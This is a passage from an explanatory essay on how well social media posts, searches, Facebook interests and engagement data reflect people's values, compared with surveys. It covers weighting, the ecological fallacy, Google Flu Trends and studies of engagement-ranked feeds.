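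*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) supports both sides. In India, the same Facebook survey typically overestimated vaccination by 39 percentage points, and its roughly 25,000 weekly responses were only as accurate as a random sample of two people. Even after weighting, 74% of its Indian respondents had been to college, compared with 13% of Indian adults. But its estimates of week-to-week change were as accurate as a random sample of about 1,900 people. In the United States, the survey also estimated the gap in vaccination between men and women far more accurately than the overall rate, though it understated the gap.

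Bradley and colleagues object that the Facebook survey got the trend wrong too, since its error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. This is compatible with the results of Yang and colleagues, who put the typical error in the weekly American change at 0.7 points. Over the 14 weeks they studied, errors of that size in the same direction would add up to about ten points. A biased source can therefore be useful for detecting weekly changes but misleading about the total change over a year.

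This suggests that a platform's data is more trustworthy for changes and comparisons in values than for their levels, if its mix of users stays the same. Pew found that Twitter's most active users posted noticeably less after Musk took over, so a shift in the values expressed there could have come from that drop in posting rather than from people changing their values.

### Can weighting repair the sample?

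Analysts can correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting each group to its share of the population. Suppose 60% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates support a policy, and graduates make up 80% of a platform's users but 40% of the population. The raw figure for support is 56%, and the weighted figure is 48%. The weighted figure is correct as long as graduates on the platform support the policy at the same rate as graduates in general, and the same holds for non-graduates.

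With one characteristic this is easy. With eight or nine, most combinations contain few people in the sample or none, so there is nothing to weight. Multilevel regression and poststratification solves this by predicting what each small group thinks before adding the groups up. Cerina and Duch (2023), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, applied it to tweets from the run-up to the 2020 American presidential election, in three steps:

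1. **Turn tweets into survey answers.** Crowd workers and a language model recorded each user's apparent state, age, sex, ethnicity, education, income, 2016 vote and voting intention. The model agreed with the human raters on users' characteristics.
2. **Fit the multilevel regression.** A statistical model estimated how each characteristic changes the chance of choosing each candidate or staying at home. Where data were thin, it borrowed from similar groups, so that a state's estimate drew on its neighbours and an age group's on the groups either side.
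3. **Poststratify.** Cerina and Duch divided the population into 117,844 cells, such as Black men aged 55–64 in Alabama with no degree, a middling income and a Republican vote in 2016. The model predicted how each cell would vote, and they added up the predictions according to the number of people in each cell, which they derived mainly from census data.

They report that their state estimates were as accurate as those of FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined polls, and those of similar models fitted to an expensive, high-quality election survey. This is a strong result for such cheap data, and it shows that an unrepresentative sample can still be useful.

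However, an election is an unusually favourable case. The model used each person's apparent 2016 vote and how each state voted in 2012 and 2016. Only five states switched parties in 2020, so past results must account for much of the accuracy. An analyst estimating how much people care about tradition has no earlier count to start from.

Like Pew's survey weights, poststratification assumes that people in the data think like the people missing from the same cell, which statisticians call ignorability. If committed Democrats post and moderate ones keep quiet, weighting the sample to the right number of Democrats still overrepresents the committed ones. Cerina and Duch add a correction term because people's choices can affect whether they turn up in the sample. In their simulations, the corrected model did about as well as random sampling in many scenarios. With real tweets, though, the analyst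 needs outside information to know whether the correction is the right size, because the sample alone doesn't show how strongly people's choices are correlated with being in it.

The vaccination surveys show how much error can remain after weighting. The Census Bureau weighted its survey by education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos poll using only age and gender, much as the Facebook survey did, the poll's estimate was two points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period. Most of the difference must therefore have come from how the surveys found their respondents. By Meng's formula, weighting that halves the correlation makes the data worth four times as many random respondents. In the earlier example, 20 million people's views would then be worth about 178 random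 respondents instead of 44.

An analyst has to know who people are to weight them. Bestvater found that 70% of TikTok users had left their profile's "bio" field empty, and people who never post give a language model little else to infer this from. Weighting also cannot correct an analyst's misreading of a post or remove a fake account.

The surest way to correct an unrepresentative dataset is to weight it until it matches a figure known to be true. Bradley and colleagues mention a survey panel that has weighted its data to the official vaccination count since June 2021, which makes its error on vaccination zero by design. There is no official count of how many people put security before freedom, so the best benchmark for values is a careful survey, which can have its own error from non-response.

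## Do national and regional estimates from likes, posts and searches agree with surveys?

Most studies comparing trace-based estimates with surveys have tested whether the two agree about differences between places or over time, such as which counties are happier or whether confidence in the economy rose last month. Few of the studies measured values in Schwartz's sense, but they all combine traces from many people and compare the results with survey answers, as anyone estimating a population's values would have to.

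### Cultural distances from Facebook interests

Facebook assigns interests to its users so that advertisers can choose whom to reach, and its advertising tools report how many users in a place have each interest. Obradovich, Özak and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding the measurement of culture with a sample of two billion humans*, collected these figures for nearly 60,000 interests, covering two billion users in 225 countries and territories. For each country, they listed the share of users with each interest. They then compared the lists using the cosine distance:

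**distance = 1 − (a·b) / (|a| × |b|)**

*a* and *b* are two countries' lists, *a·b* is the sum of the products of matching shares, and |*a*| is the square root of the sum of *a*'s squared shares. Suppose there are only two interests, football and church. In country A, 40% of users are interested in football and 30% in church, and in country B the percentages are reversed. The products add up to 0.24, and |*a*| and |*b*| are both 0.5, so the distance is 1 − 0.24/0.25, or 0.04. In country C, 80% are interested in football and 60% in church. Its distance from A is zero because the proportions are the same, even though each interest is twice as common in C. The distance therefore depends on the mix of a country's interests, not on how widespread they are overall.

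Obradovich and colleagues compared their Facebook distances with cultural distances based on the World Values Survey. Across the 69 countries for which they had every measure, the correlation was 0.54, so one set of distances accounts for about 29% of the variation in the other. The Facebook distances also had small positive correlations with differences in language, religion, geography and genes.

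The groupings look sensible. The United States comes out next to Canada, Germany next to Austria, and Brazil close to Portugal. Within Germany, the data show a division between east and west. Of the European regions examined, only Flanders and Donegal were closer to a region in another country than to any region in their own. But national television, shops and sports leagues could produce much of this pattern without any difference in what people think is important.

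Interests assigned for advertising are an odd measure of values. Facebook infers them from users' profiles, likes, clicks, downloads and visits to other websites. According to a summary by Obradovich and colleagues on VoxEU, an economics website, it also uses location data that can show whether someone goes to church or to football matches. An interest in a topic doesn't imply approval of it. For example, a committed atheist may read a lot about religion. Obradovich and colleagues acknowledge that if people in a place spend a lot of time on religious websites, we can't know how important religion is to them personally. Facebook also chooses which interests are on its list, and leaves out topics it bans, such as sex.

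Obradovich and colleagues set out to measure culture broadly, including interests such as video games and socks. They argue that any researcher who counts religion but not television is applying the standards of their own culture. This is a reasonable argument for studying culture as a whole, but such a broad measure is harder to use for values. They needed 29 statistical components to capture 80% of the variation between countries in Facebook interests, compared with 11 for the survey questions. Some of the extra components probably reflect tastes in food and sport, which the survey doesn't ask about.

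A large distance between two countries also doesn't show which of them puts more weight on tradition, or whether they differ on tradition at all. Obradovich and colleagues did try to predict specific traits from the interests, and report an average correlation of 0.6 between the predicted and measured traits. But the nearly 50 traits range from generosity to beef consumption, so the average doesn't show how well the method predicts values. The researchers say their measure "emphatically cannot substitute" for traditional approaches.

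### Happy words in less happy counties

The largest regional test of posts concerns well-being, and it revealed an error that a study of values could easily repeat. Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, analysed over a billion tweets posted from 2009 to 2015 by 5.73 million users whose location they could establish. They compared estimates from these tweets with 1.73 million answers to a Gallup survey about life satisfaction, happiness, worry and sadness. The comparison covered 1,208 American counties, each with at least 300 Gallup respondents.

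Some of the word lists gave correlations with the wrong sign. Counties that used more happy words were, on average, less satisfied with life. The correlation was −0.21 for the positive emotion words in LIWC, a popular word-counting program, and −0.27 for LabMT, a list of about 10,000 common words that people had rated from sad to happy.

A few very common words caused most of the error. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of all the LIWC positive words in the tweets. People write "lol" to flirt, be ironic or soften a remark, as well as to show amusement. Misleading positive words like these were more common in the South and Southeast, and "lol", "love" and "good" were more common where incomes were lower. Since people in richer counties tend to be more satisfied with their lives, the word list partly measured regional style and poverty. Some negative words, such as "frustrating",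 "embarrassing" and "weird", were more common in happier counties, probably because older and better-educated people use them more.

Removing just the three words changed LIWC's correlation with happiness from −0.13 to 0.13, which corrects the sign but still leaves a poor estimate.

Machine learning methods did better. Some were trained on hand-labelled sentences, and one on the posts of people who had answered a survey. Estimates from all of them correlated in the expected direction with life satisfaction and happiness. A model trained directly on counties' tweets and Gallup scores did best, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.64, though it had the advantage of training on the same kind of data it was tested on. In a smaller set of 373 counties, models built on tweets from 2012 and 2013 predicted well-being in 2015 and 2016 almost as well as in the original period.

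Some of this success may come from measuring wealth rather than well-being. An index of county income and education correlates with life satisfaction at 0.59, about the same as the best model, without using any tweets. When Jaidka and colleagues controlled for income and education, most of the associations shrank considerably, although some of the machine learning methods still added information about happiness. People in prosperous counties write more about taxes and mortgages, and a model can learn to treat these words as signs of life satisfaction. A model of values could similarly learn which words rich or religious regions use, and then miss a change in values that doesn't affect those words.

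Weighting the Twitter and Gallup samples to match the population on age, gender, income and education changed the correlations by less than 0.10. This suggests that the word lists failed because of the words they counted rather than who was on Twitter.

How researchers combine posts also matters. The World Happiness Report (2023) describes a first generation of studies that pooled random tweets, and a second that combined each person's tweets before averaging over people, so that each person counted once regardless of how often they posted.

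### Religiosity in Turkey

*Validating Digital Traces with Survey Data* (Yörük, Kına and colleagues, 2023) is closer to values, because it is about religion. It compares 301,291 Twitter users in Turkey with a survey of 1,942 people across the country's twelve main regions. A language model classified tweets as religious if they expressed devotion, quoted scripture or used religious phrases, for example in a greeting. The researchers counted users as religious if they had posted, retweeted or favourited at least one religious tweet in the previous two years.

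This rule classified 47% of the Twitter users as religious. In the survey, 62% of people described themselves as religious or very religious. The Twitter data included about three times as many men as women, so Yörük and colleagues used multilevel regression and poststratification to adjust for gender, age and region. This raised the estimate to 51%, which closed about a quarter of the gap.

Even the 51% depends heavily on the counting rule. The classifier assigned the average tweet about a 3.5% probability of being religious. If every tweet independently had that probability, a user with ten tweets would have a 30% chance of counting as religious, and a user with 100 tweets a 97% chance. The rule therefore partly measures how much people tweet, and a three-year window would have produced a higher estimate. Yörük and colleagues also averaged the probabilities for each user, which gave a mean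 score of 0.04, compared with 0.62 for a survey score on the same 0-to-1 scale.

The Twitter measures matched the survey much better on differences between groups. Across 96 groups defined by age, gender and region, the rank correlations between the Twitter measures and the survey's questions about self-described religiosity, prayer and fasting ranged from 0.49 to 0.59. The survey's own questions correlated with one another about as strongly. Each group had only about 20 survey respondents, so chance errors in the survey probably lowered all of these correlations.

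The averaged score tracked the regional pattern better than the yes-or-no rule did, although it was a very poor estimate of how religious the country is overall. A researcher could reasonably use it to say which regions are more religious, but not to decide whether religious people are a majority.

### Tweets about jobs

Agreement over time is harder to judge than agreement between places. For *From Tweets to Polls* (2010), O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues collected a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009 and selected those that mentioned topics such as "jobs". For each day, they divided the number of "jobs" tweets containing a positive word by the number containing a negative one. The 15-day average of this ratio had a correlation of 0.73 with Gallup's daily index of confidence in the economy.

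The word list led to many errors. For instance, "will" counted as positive even when it was only a verb. O'Connor and colleagues expected such errors to cancel out over many tweets, unless they were correlated with something that also affects opinion, such as dialect. Jaidka and colleagues later found such correlated errors in the county data.

In *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues tested whether the link had lasted, using a different collection of "jobs" tweets and the University of Michigan's consumer survey. For 2008 and 2009, they found a correlation of 0.65, almost the same as the original result for that survey. The link seemed to hold through 2011 and then disappeared.

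They first suspected that advertisements and irrelevant tweets were hiding the signal, so they sorted the tweets into categories. The table gives the correlation with the Michigan index in 2008 and 2009 for two ways of turning the same counts into a daily score.

| Tweets containing "jobs" | Positive ÷ negative tweets | (Positive − negative) ÷ all tweets |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| News and politics | 0.17 | 0.30 |
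| Personal | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Advertisements | 0.71 | −0.24 |
| Irrelevant | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Other | 0.19 | 0.43 |

With the original formula, tweets about people's own jobs had a negative correlation with confidence in the economy. Irrelevant tweets, many of them about Steve Jobs, had a fairly strong positive correlation, and job adverts had the strongest. More job adverts could in principle go with a better economy, but their correlation changed sign with the second formula, which makes that explanation unlikely. The overall correlation was zero with the second formula, so O'Connor and colleagues would have reported no link if they had happened to choose it.

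The correlation was also erratic, at 0.21 in 2008, 0.66 in 2009, −0.03 in 2010, 0.54 in 2011 and 0.02 in 2012. This doesn't look like a good measure that became gradually less accurate as Twitter changed.

Two series that each drift up or down will often correlate even if they are unrelated. Confidence in the economy fell in 2008 and recovered in 2009, so any other series that fell and then rose over the same period would have matched it. The hundreds of daily figures mostly record this one fall and recovery, so they are not hundreds of separate observations. Averaging over 30 days makes the problem worse, because it removes the daily changes that could have shown the two series moving differently.

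Conrad and colleagues therefore counted how often the two series moved in the same direction. They did so 47% of the time from day to day and 52% from week to week, about what chance would produce. The monthly figure was 70% if each month began on the 1st, but 61% if it began on the 2nd. They concluded that the original link and the later results that had seemed to extend it, including some of their own, were probably coincidences.

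Pokhriyal, Dara and colleagues (2020), in *Social media data reveals signal for public consumer perceptions*, report that social media does contain information about consumer confidence. Conrad and colleagues describe an index based on tweets with phrases such as "fired" and "axed", which closely followed claims for unemployment insurance from 2011 until mid-2014, then diverged from them and did not recover. Since a measure can stop working even after agreeing with its benchmark for three years, a developer who relies on one needs to keep paying for a survey to check it against.

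### When the search engine changes

Google Flu Trends is the best-known case of a trace-based measure going wrong. It used searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu-like symptoms. The CDC publishes figures based on medical reports, but typically about two weeks late, and Google hoped to provide estimates sooner.

Google's engineers searched 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points from the CDC. With so many terms and so few data points, some terms were bound to match by accident or because they followed the same seasons. The engineers threw out searches about high school basketball, which is popular in winter. But the first version of their flu model still completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season.

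A revised version of Google's flu model overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. During the 2012–13 season, its estimate reached more than double the CDC's figure. A simple projection from three-week-old CDC reports was more accurate. The searches still contained some useful information, because a model that combined them with the older CDC reports had about half the average error of Google's estimates and was also more accurate than the projection from CDC reports alone.

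Changes to the search engine were part of the problem. In June 2011, Google reported that it had begun to suggest related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough or fever. Someone who looked up "flu" might now click on a suggested search about flu treatments, and someone with a cough might go on to search for the difference between flu and a cold. Both kinds of search rose and fell with the errors in Google's estimates. The engineers had assumed that a given amount of flu would always produce the same searches, but these changes altered what people searched for. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a follow-up on the 2013–14 season, attributes the errors at least partly to changes to the search algorithm, and also to the engineers' decision not to use earlier CDC reports in their model.

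Researchers noticed these errors because the CDC kept publishing its own count. If a search engine began suggesting prayers to people who look up funerals, an index of religious values based on searches would rise, but researchers would have no weekly count to check it against.

### Searches that surveys missed

The strongest case for using searches involves an attitude that people have reason to hide from interviewers. Stephens-Davidowitz (2014), in *The cost of racial animus on a black candidate*, measured the share of Google searches that included a common slur for black people in each of 196 media markets, which together contained more than 99% of American voters. He used searches from 2004 to 2007, so dislike of Barack Obama as a presidential candidate could not have caused them. He then compared Obama's share of the vote in 2008 with the share that John Kerry, the white Democratic candidate,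 received in 2004.

The American Prospect compares Denver with Wheeling, West Virginia. Given the national swing to the Democrats, Obama should have won about 57% of the vote in both cities. He won 57% in Denver, which had the fourth-lowest rate of these searches in the country, but less than 48% in Wheeling, which had the seventh-highest.

Across all the markets, with a full set of controls, Obama's vote share was about 1.8 points lower for each standard deviation increase in the search rate. The average market was 2.34 standard deviations above the lowest one, and multiplying the two figures gives a national loss of about 4.2 points. This assumes that Obama lost no votes to racial hostility in Laredo, Texas, the largely Hispanic city with the lowest search rate. The estimate for 2012 was 4.0 points. Stephens-Davidowitz reports that estimates from searches are 1.5 to 3 times as large as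 those based on surveys.

The obvious objection is that places with many such searches were turning against Democrats anyway. Stephens-Davidowitz tested this in several ways:

- **Other Democrats.** In polls from early 2008 that matched each candidate against the Republican John McCain, Obama did worse than Hillary Clinton among white voters in states with more of these searches.
- **Other elections.** The search rate had no significant relationship with changes in the Democratic vote for the House of Representatives over the same period.
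- **Other voters.** In exit polls, the search rate was related to the change in white voters' support between Kerry and Obama, but not to the change in black voters' support.

None of these is a randomised experiment, but together they leave few plausible explanations other than race.

Stephens-Davidowitz also compared the searches with the General Social Survey, which had asked white Americans if they supported a law against interracial marriage. Across 45 states, the correlation was 0.6. Some of the disagreement comes from tiny survey samples. Wyoming looks unusually prejudiced in the survey because two of its eight white respondents supported such a law. In the survey, states that had voted more heavily for Kerry also had less opposition to interracial marriage, but the search rate had no significant relationship with Kerry's vote. Stephens-Davidowitz suggests that Democrats under-report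 their prejudice because it is more embarrassing among them. The two measures may also have captured somewhat different things, since a person can enjoy racist jokes and still oppose a ban on interracial marriage.

What convinces me more than the correlation of 0.6 is that the searches predicted something people did in a secret ballot.

### Values or curiosity

Stephens-Davidowitz found that the share of searches containing the word "God" accounts for 65% of the variation between states in how many people believe in God, even though the most common such search is for *God of War*, a video game. Gamers don't distort the comparison between states as long as they are about equally common everywhere, because they then raise every state's figure by a similar amount.

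Searches for the slur were harder to interpret, because some people look up the word itself or search for song lyrics. About a quarter of the searches that included it also included "jokes", and these led to pages that mocked black people. Stephens-Davidowitz controlled for how often people in each area searched for "African American", the spelling common in rap lyrics, and swear words in general. The estimated effect on Obama's vote became somewhat larger, as we would expect if searches made out of curiosity had been adding noise.

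This works for a slur because few people without hostility search for jokes about it. Most values have no search term so closely tied to them. Someone who searches for burglar alarms may care about security, or may have just been burgled. Someone with settled faith may never look anything up about it, while someone with doubts may search often. A search shows what a person wanted to find at that moment, and people don't usually search for what they already have. Searches are therefore most useful for a specific attitude that people hide, when researchers can check the result against behaviour such as voting, although even then they measure an attitude rather than a value.

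### From places to people

An estimate from traces can match a survey across regions without revealing the values of each person who left the traces. Assuming that a relationship between groups also holds between the individuals in them is called the ecological fallacy.

Two invented counties have 100 people each. In the richer county, 20 people often write "love" in their posts. Of those 20, 19 are satisfied with their lives, compared with 60 of the other 80. In the poorer county, 60 people often write "love". Of those 60, 42 are satisfied, compared with 20 of the other 40.

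| | Often write "love" | Satisfied, among those who do | Satisfied, among those who don't | Satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer county | 20% | 95% | 75% | 79% |
| Poorer county | 60% | 70% | 50% | 62% |

The county that uses "love" more is less satisfied. But in both counties, the people who use the word are 20 points more satisfied than those who don't. The reason is that money raises satisfaction in one county, and the word happens to be more popular in the other. For counties of equal size, the relationship across all the people is the sum of two parts:

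**covariance across people = average covariance within counties + covariance between county averages**

In this example, 0.023 = 0.040 − 0.017. A researcher with only county averages sees the last term, −0.017, which here has the opposite sign to the total.

Jaidka and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they studied 2,321 Facebook users who had answered the same questions as the Gallup sample. Among these individuals, use of words on the LIWC positive list had a very weak positive correlation with well-being (0.04), whereas the correlation across counties was negative. The comparison is imperfect because the individuals' posts came from Facebook and the counties' from Twitter.

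Even when correlations for individuals and counties have the same sign, they usually differ in strength. The machine learning methods had correlations below 0.25 with individuals' well-being, much lower than the best results for counties. Averaging over thousands of people removes most of the quirks that make one person's posts hard to interpret. A method can therefore rank counties well and still be nearly useless for inferring what an individual chatbot user cares about.

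Agreement between places may be enough to support a claim about places, such as which Turkish regions are more religious, if it also holds in places or years that the researchers didn't use to build the measure. Stephens-Davidowitz's estimate of the votes Obama lost is a claim of this kind. It assumes that hostility in an area reduced his vote there, but not that the people who made the searches were the ones who voted against him. For a claim about how many people in a country hold a value, the estimated level must also be right, and Meng's identity shows how far off it can be even in a huge dataset.

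A claim about individuals also requires the relationship between trace and value to be the same within places as between them, so nothing that varies from place to place, such as income, age or local slang, can affect both. Researchers can partly test this by comparing only similar places. When Jaidka and colleagues compared counties only with others in the same state or region, the pattern stayed the same, but controlling for income and education weakened it a lot. The direct test is to compare traces and survey answers from the same people.

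## Do clicks show what people want?

Platforms collect more data on engagement (clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent) than on any other behaviour. Most large social media platforms rank their feeds by predicted engagement. This treats engagement as a revealed preference and assumes that a person who watches a video to the end wanted to see it.

The argument for trusting engagement is that people may tell a survey they want serious news in order to look good, while the articles they open show what they really want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that economists have usually trusted behaviour more than what people say they want. The argument against is that a click takes a fraction of a second and records an impulse the person may later regret.

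### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the crisps. The host refills the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. Their mathematical model applies this to a person scrolling through a feed. It assumes the platform's sole aim is to make its users better off, but it can see only how long they stay.

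Each user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The deliberate self can end the session only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. It also decides whether to open the app in the first place, allowing for the time that the impulsive self will waste. The outcome depends on four quantities:

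- ***v*** is the average value of an item to the deliberate self while it is still interested.
- ***W*** is the value of what the user would otherwise do with the time.
- ***q*** is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more.
- ***p*** is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

Until the deliberate self has had enough, the user views 1/(1−*q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that, the user keeps scrolling for as long as the impulsive self stays hooked, which adds *p*/(1−*p*) items on average. These are worth nothing to the deliberate self and cost *W* each. Adding the two phases gives:

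**average session length = 1/(1−*q*) + *p*/(1−*p*)**

**average benefit = (*v*−*W*)/(1−*q*) − *pW*/(1−*p*)**

If the average benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero. In the invented example below, *W* is 1 and *v* is 1.5.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Content that stays interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
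| More moreish content | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| The longest sessions moreishness can produce | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees sessions of 14 items in both the second and third rows, and can't tell from their length that one feed is worth seven times as much to users as the other. If it keeps making the content more moreish for as long as sessions get longer, sessions reach 15 items and users gain nothing from the platform. After one more increase they quit altogether, and the company would struggle to understand why, because its figures had improved until then.

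Engagement is a good guide when better content makes sessions longer, as in the second row. It can also be a good guide, up to a point, when moreish content is also more enjoyable. Suppose that *v* in the starting feed rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 added to *p*. The user's benefit then rises from 5 to a peak of 6, at 11 items per session. But a platform that followed engagement would go well past that peak, because sessions keep getting longer until they reach nearly 19 items, where the benefit has fallen to zero.

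The model also treats the deliberate self's preferences as the person's real ones, an ethical assumption that not everyone will accept. Someone who enjoys silly videos and vaguely feels they should be reading about economics might be better off ignoring the feeling. And the equations can't show how moreish real feeds are, so settling the dispute requires evidence from real users.

### What Twitter's ranking showed people

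In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users through a website for paid online tasks. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. On average, 2.35 tweets appeared in both groups of ten. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Some took part more than once, which gave 1,730 sets of answers.

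The table gives Milli and colleagues' figures for political tweets, as judged by the participants.

| Share of political tweets that | Most recent first | Ranked by engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressed hostility to the other political side | 38% | 46% |
| Came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Came from the opposing side | 11% | 16% |

Both sets of tweets depend on who the person follows, but only one also depends on predicted engagement, so comparing them shows what the ranking added to people's own choices. With the ranking, people saw more anger and hostility. The share of tweets from their opponents also rose more than the share from their allies, so the ranking didn't create a filter bubble.

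Participants slightly preferred the tweets from the engagement-based ranking to the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the most recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. In Twitter's own earlier experiments, people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking. Extra time on the site was therefore a poor sign that people were seeing the political tweets they said they wanted.

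A defender of clicks could reply that people don't like to admit they enjoy hostile arguments. Participants also had to judge how angry and hostile the tweets were, which may have made some of them less willing to ask for more. They were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

### What a feed of stated preferences would contain

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ones Twitter's ranking had chosen. But hostility fell almost entirely because the new ranking removed attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new ranking was less partisan mainly because it dropped tweets by the reader's political opponents. Ranking tweets by what people say they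 want could therefore show them more of what they already believe.

The pool was small, and Twitter had chosen about half of it for engagement, so it may have contained few polite tweets from the other side for anyone to ask for. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the ranking cut hostile content a lot without showing people more from their own side. (Researchers have since tried re-ranking feeds by values that users choose.)

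A longer experiment, published in *Nature* in May 2026, measured people's experience of a whole feed instead of single posts. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes the results. William Brady and colleagues randomly gave 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by engagement, one put the newest first, and one reduced the influence of very heavy posters and toxic posts. Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. After the election, users of the third feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed. This result is harder to dismiss because people have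 less reason to flatter themselves about whether they enjoy an app than about whether they like angry tweets. However, Bluesky's users lean left and may not react as others would.

### Likes, reposts and replies

Some kinds of engagement may be better evidence of what people want than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the feeds of 715 American X users with their answers to questions about Schwartz's values. A language model labelled the values in each post. The researchers then calculated rank correlations between how important each value was to a person and how strongly it featured in different parts of their use of X.

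People's values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed. For the posts among these that X's ranking promoted, the correlation was −0.15. X tended to promote posts about tradition, obeying rules and a secure society, and to demote posts about caring for others. The correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

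The researchers also recorded what users did in the 24 hours after they had installed a browser extension:

| What the user did with a post | Correlation with own values, Democrats | Correlation with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposted it | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liked it | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replied to it | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply to a post because they disagree with it. But code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. If a user argues with posts they object to, a ranking with these weights will show them more such posts. This would explain why the posts X promoted fitted people's values worse than the accounts they had chosen to follow. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation with an experiment, and the table rests on only 961 actions by 149 people.

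The correlations for reposts may be high partly because reposts and survey answers share the same error. A repost is public, so people may repost whatever makes them look good to their followers, just as they may give flattering answers in a survey. Likes are less conspicuous, and their correlations were lower. A thumbs-up for a chatbot's reply is normally private, but it has other problems.

### Young adults who built a feed

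Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked young Americans why they engage with things they say they don't want. In a survey, participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react to them instinctively. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them, according to how much they wanted similar posts in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but didn't engage with such posts any more than with those from low-quality sources.

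The researchers screened out four people who showed no gap between coins and engagement, so the study can't show how common the gap is. The final sample was 20 people aged 19 to 24. In interviews of about an hour, each picked one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and built a news feed for that user from 15 real Facebook posts. They then compared it with a feed that ranked the same posts by total engagement.

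Most were more satisfied with the feed they had built, and one called the other a "war zone". This isn't strong evidence, because people tend to like what they have just made, and the engagement feed wasn't personalised to anyone. The participants' explanations of the gap are more useful:

- Controversial posts attract reactions even from people who would prefer not to see them.
- Platforms earn money by keeping people's attention, whatever they pay attention to.
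- A small number of very active, opinionated users react most, so a ranking based on total engagement mostly follows them.

The last explanation is the same problem as with heavy posters, but for likes and comments instead of posts. One participant also said that liking a single conspiracy post had led to many similar ones.

The feeds they built were about as politically mixed as the engagement feed, unlike the re-ranked timelines in the Twitter study. One possible reason is that they were choosing for a fictional student. Balance was among the values they mentioned most, and it may be easier to recommend opposing views to someone else than to read them regularly. The 15 posts also included both sides by design.

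Four participants produced something close to the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, because they approached the task as a company would. The other two wanted the feed to be educational and trustworthy but didn't know which news outlets were reliable. A developer who followed these two participants' choices would have misunderstood what they wanted, even though the choices were slow and deliberate.

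### What news readers forget to mention

People can also state their preferences honestly and still leave a lot out. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) analysed six months of records from a mobile news app that asks users which categories of news interest them. For 77% of the 698 users with enough data, the category they clicked on most was among their stated interests.

Much of that agreement would occur by chance. When Park replaced each user's list of interests with another user's, the match was still 62%. With random lists of the same length, weighted towards popular categories, it was 55%. The chance matches are this high because the app's users click on much the same things, with a single category receiving 69% of all clicks.

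Park also compared each user's stated interests with the three categories they clicked on most:

**overlap = categories in both lists / categories in either list**

Someone who ticks politics, business and science but mostly reads politics, crime and weather has one category in both lists and five in total, so their overlap is 0.2. The average overlap was 0.23, compared with 0.16 and 0.14 for the two kinds of chance match. It is low partly because a person who ticks ten categories can't score above 0.3, even if the three they read most are all on the list. Users with only a few clicks also lowered the average, which was 0.30 among those with at least five. Still, people's lists clearly left out much of what they later read. A person filling in a form may not think of the weather, or know that a crime in their town will later interest them.

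The clicks may not have been the better measure of interest. About 65% of them came from the app's headline sections, where people choose from articles the app has selected. When users went to a category page instead, their clicks matched their stated interests more closely. The records also show only that someone opened an article, so a person who closes it in disgust counts the same as one who reads to the end.

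### Paying to use an app less

Someone who trusts clicks can answer most of these results by arguing that what people say is weaker evidence of what they want than what they do. The experiment in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) avoids this objection by comparing two kinds of behaviour. If the time people spend on an app shows how much they want to use it, they should have no reason to pay for a tool that stops them.

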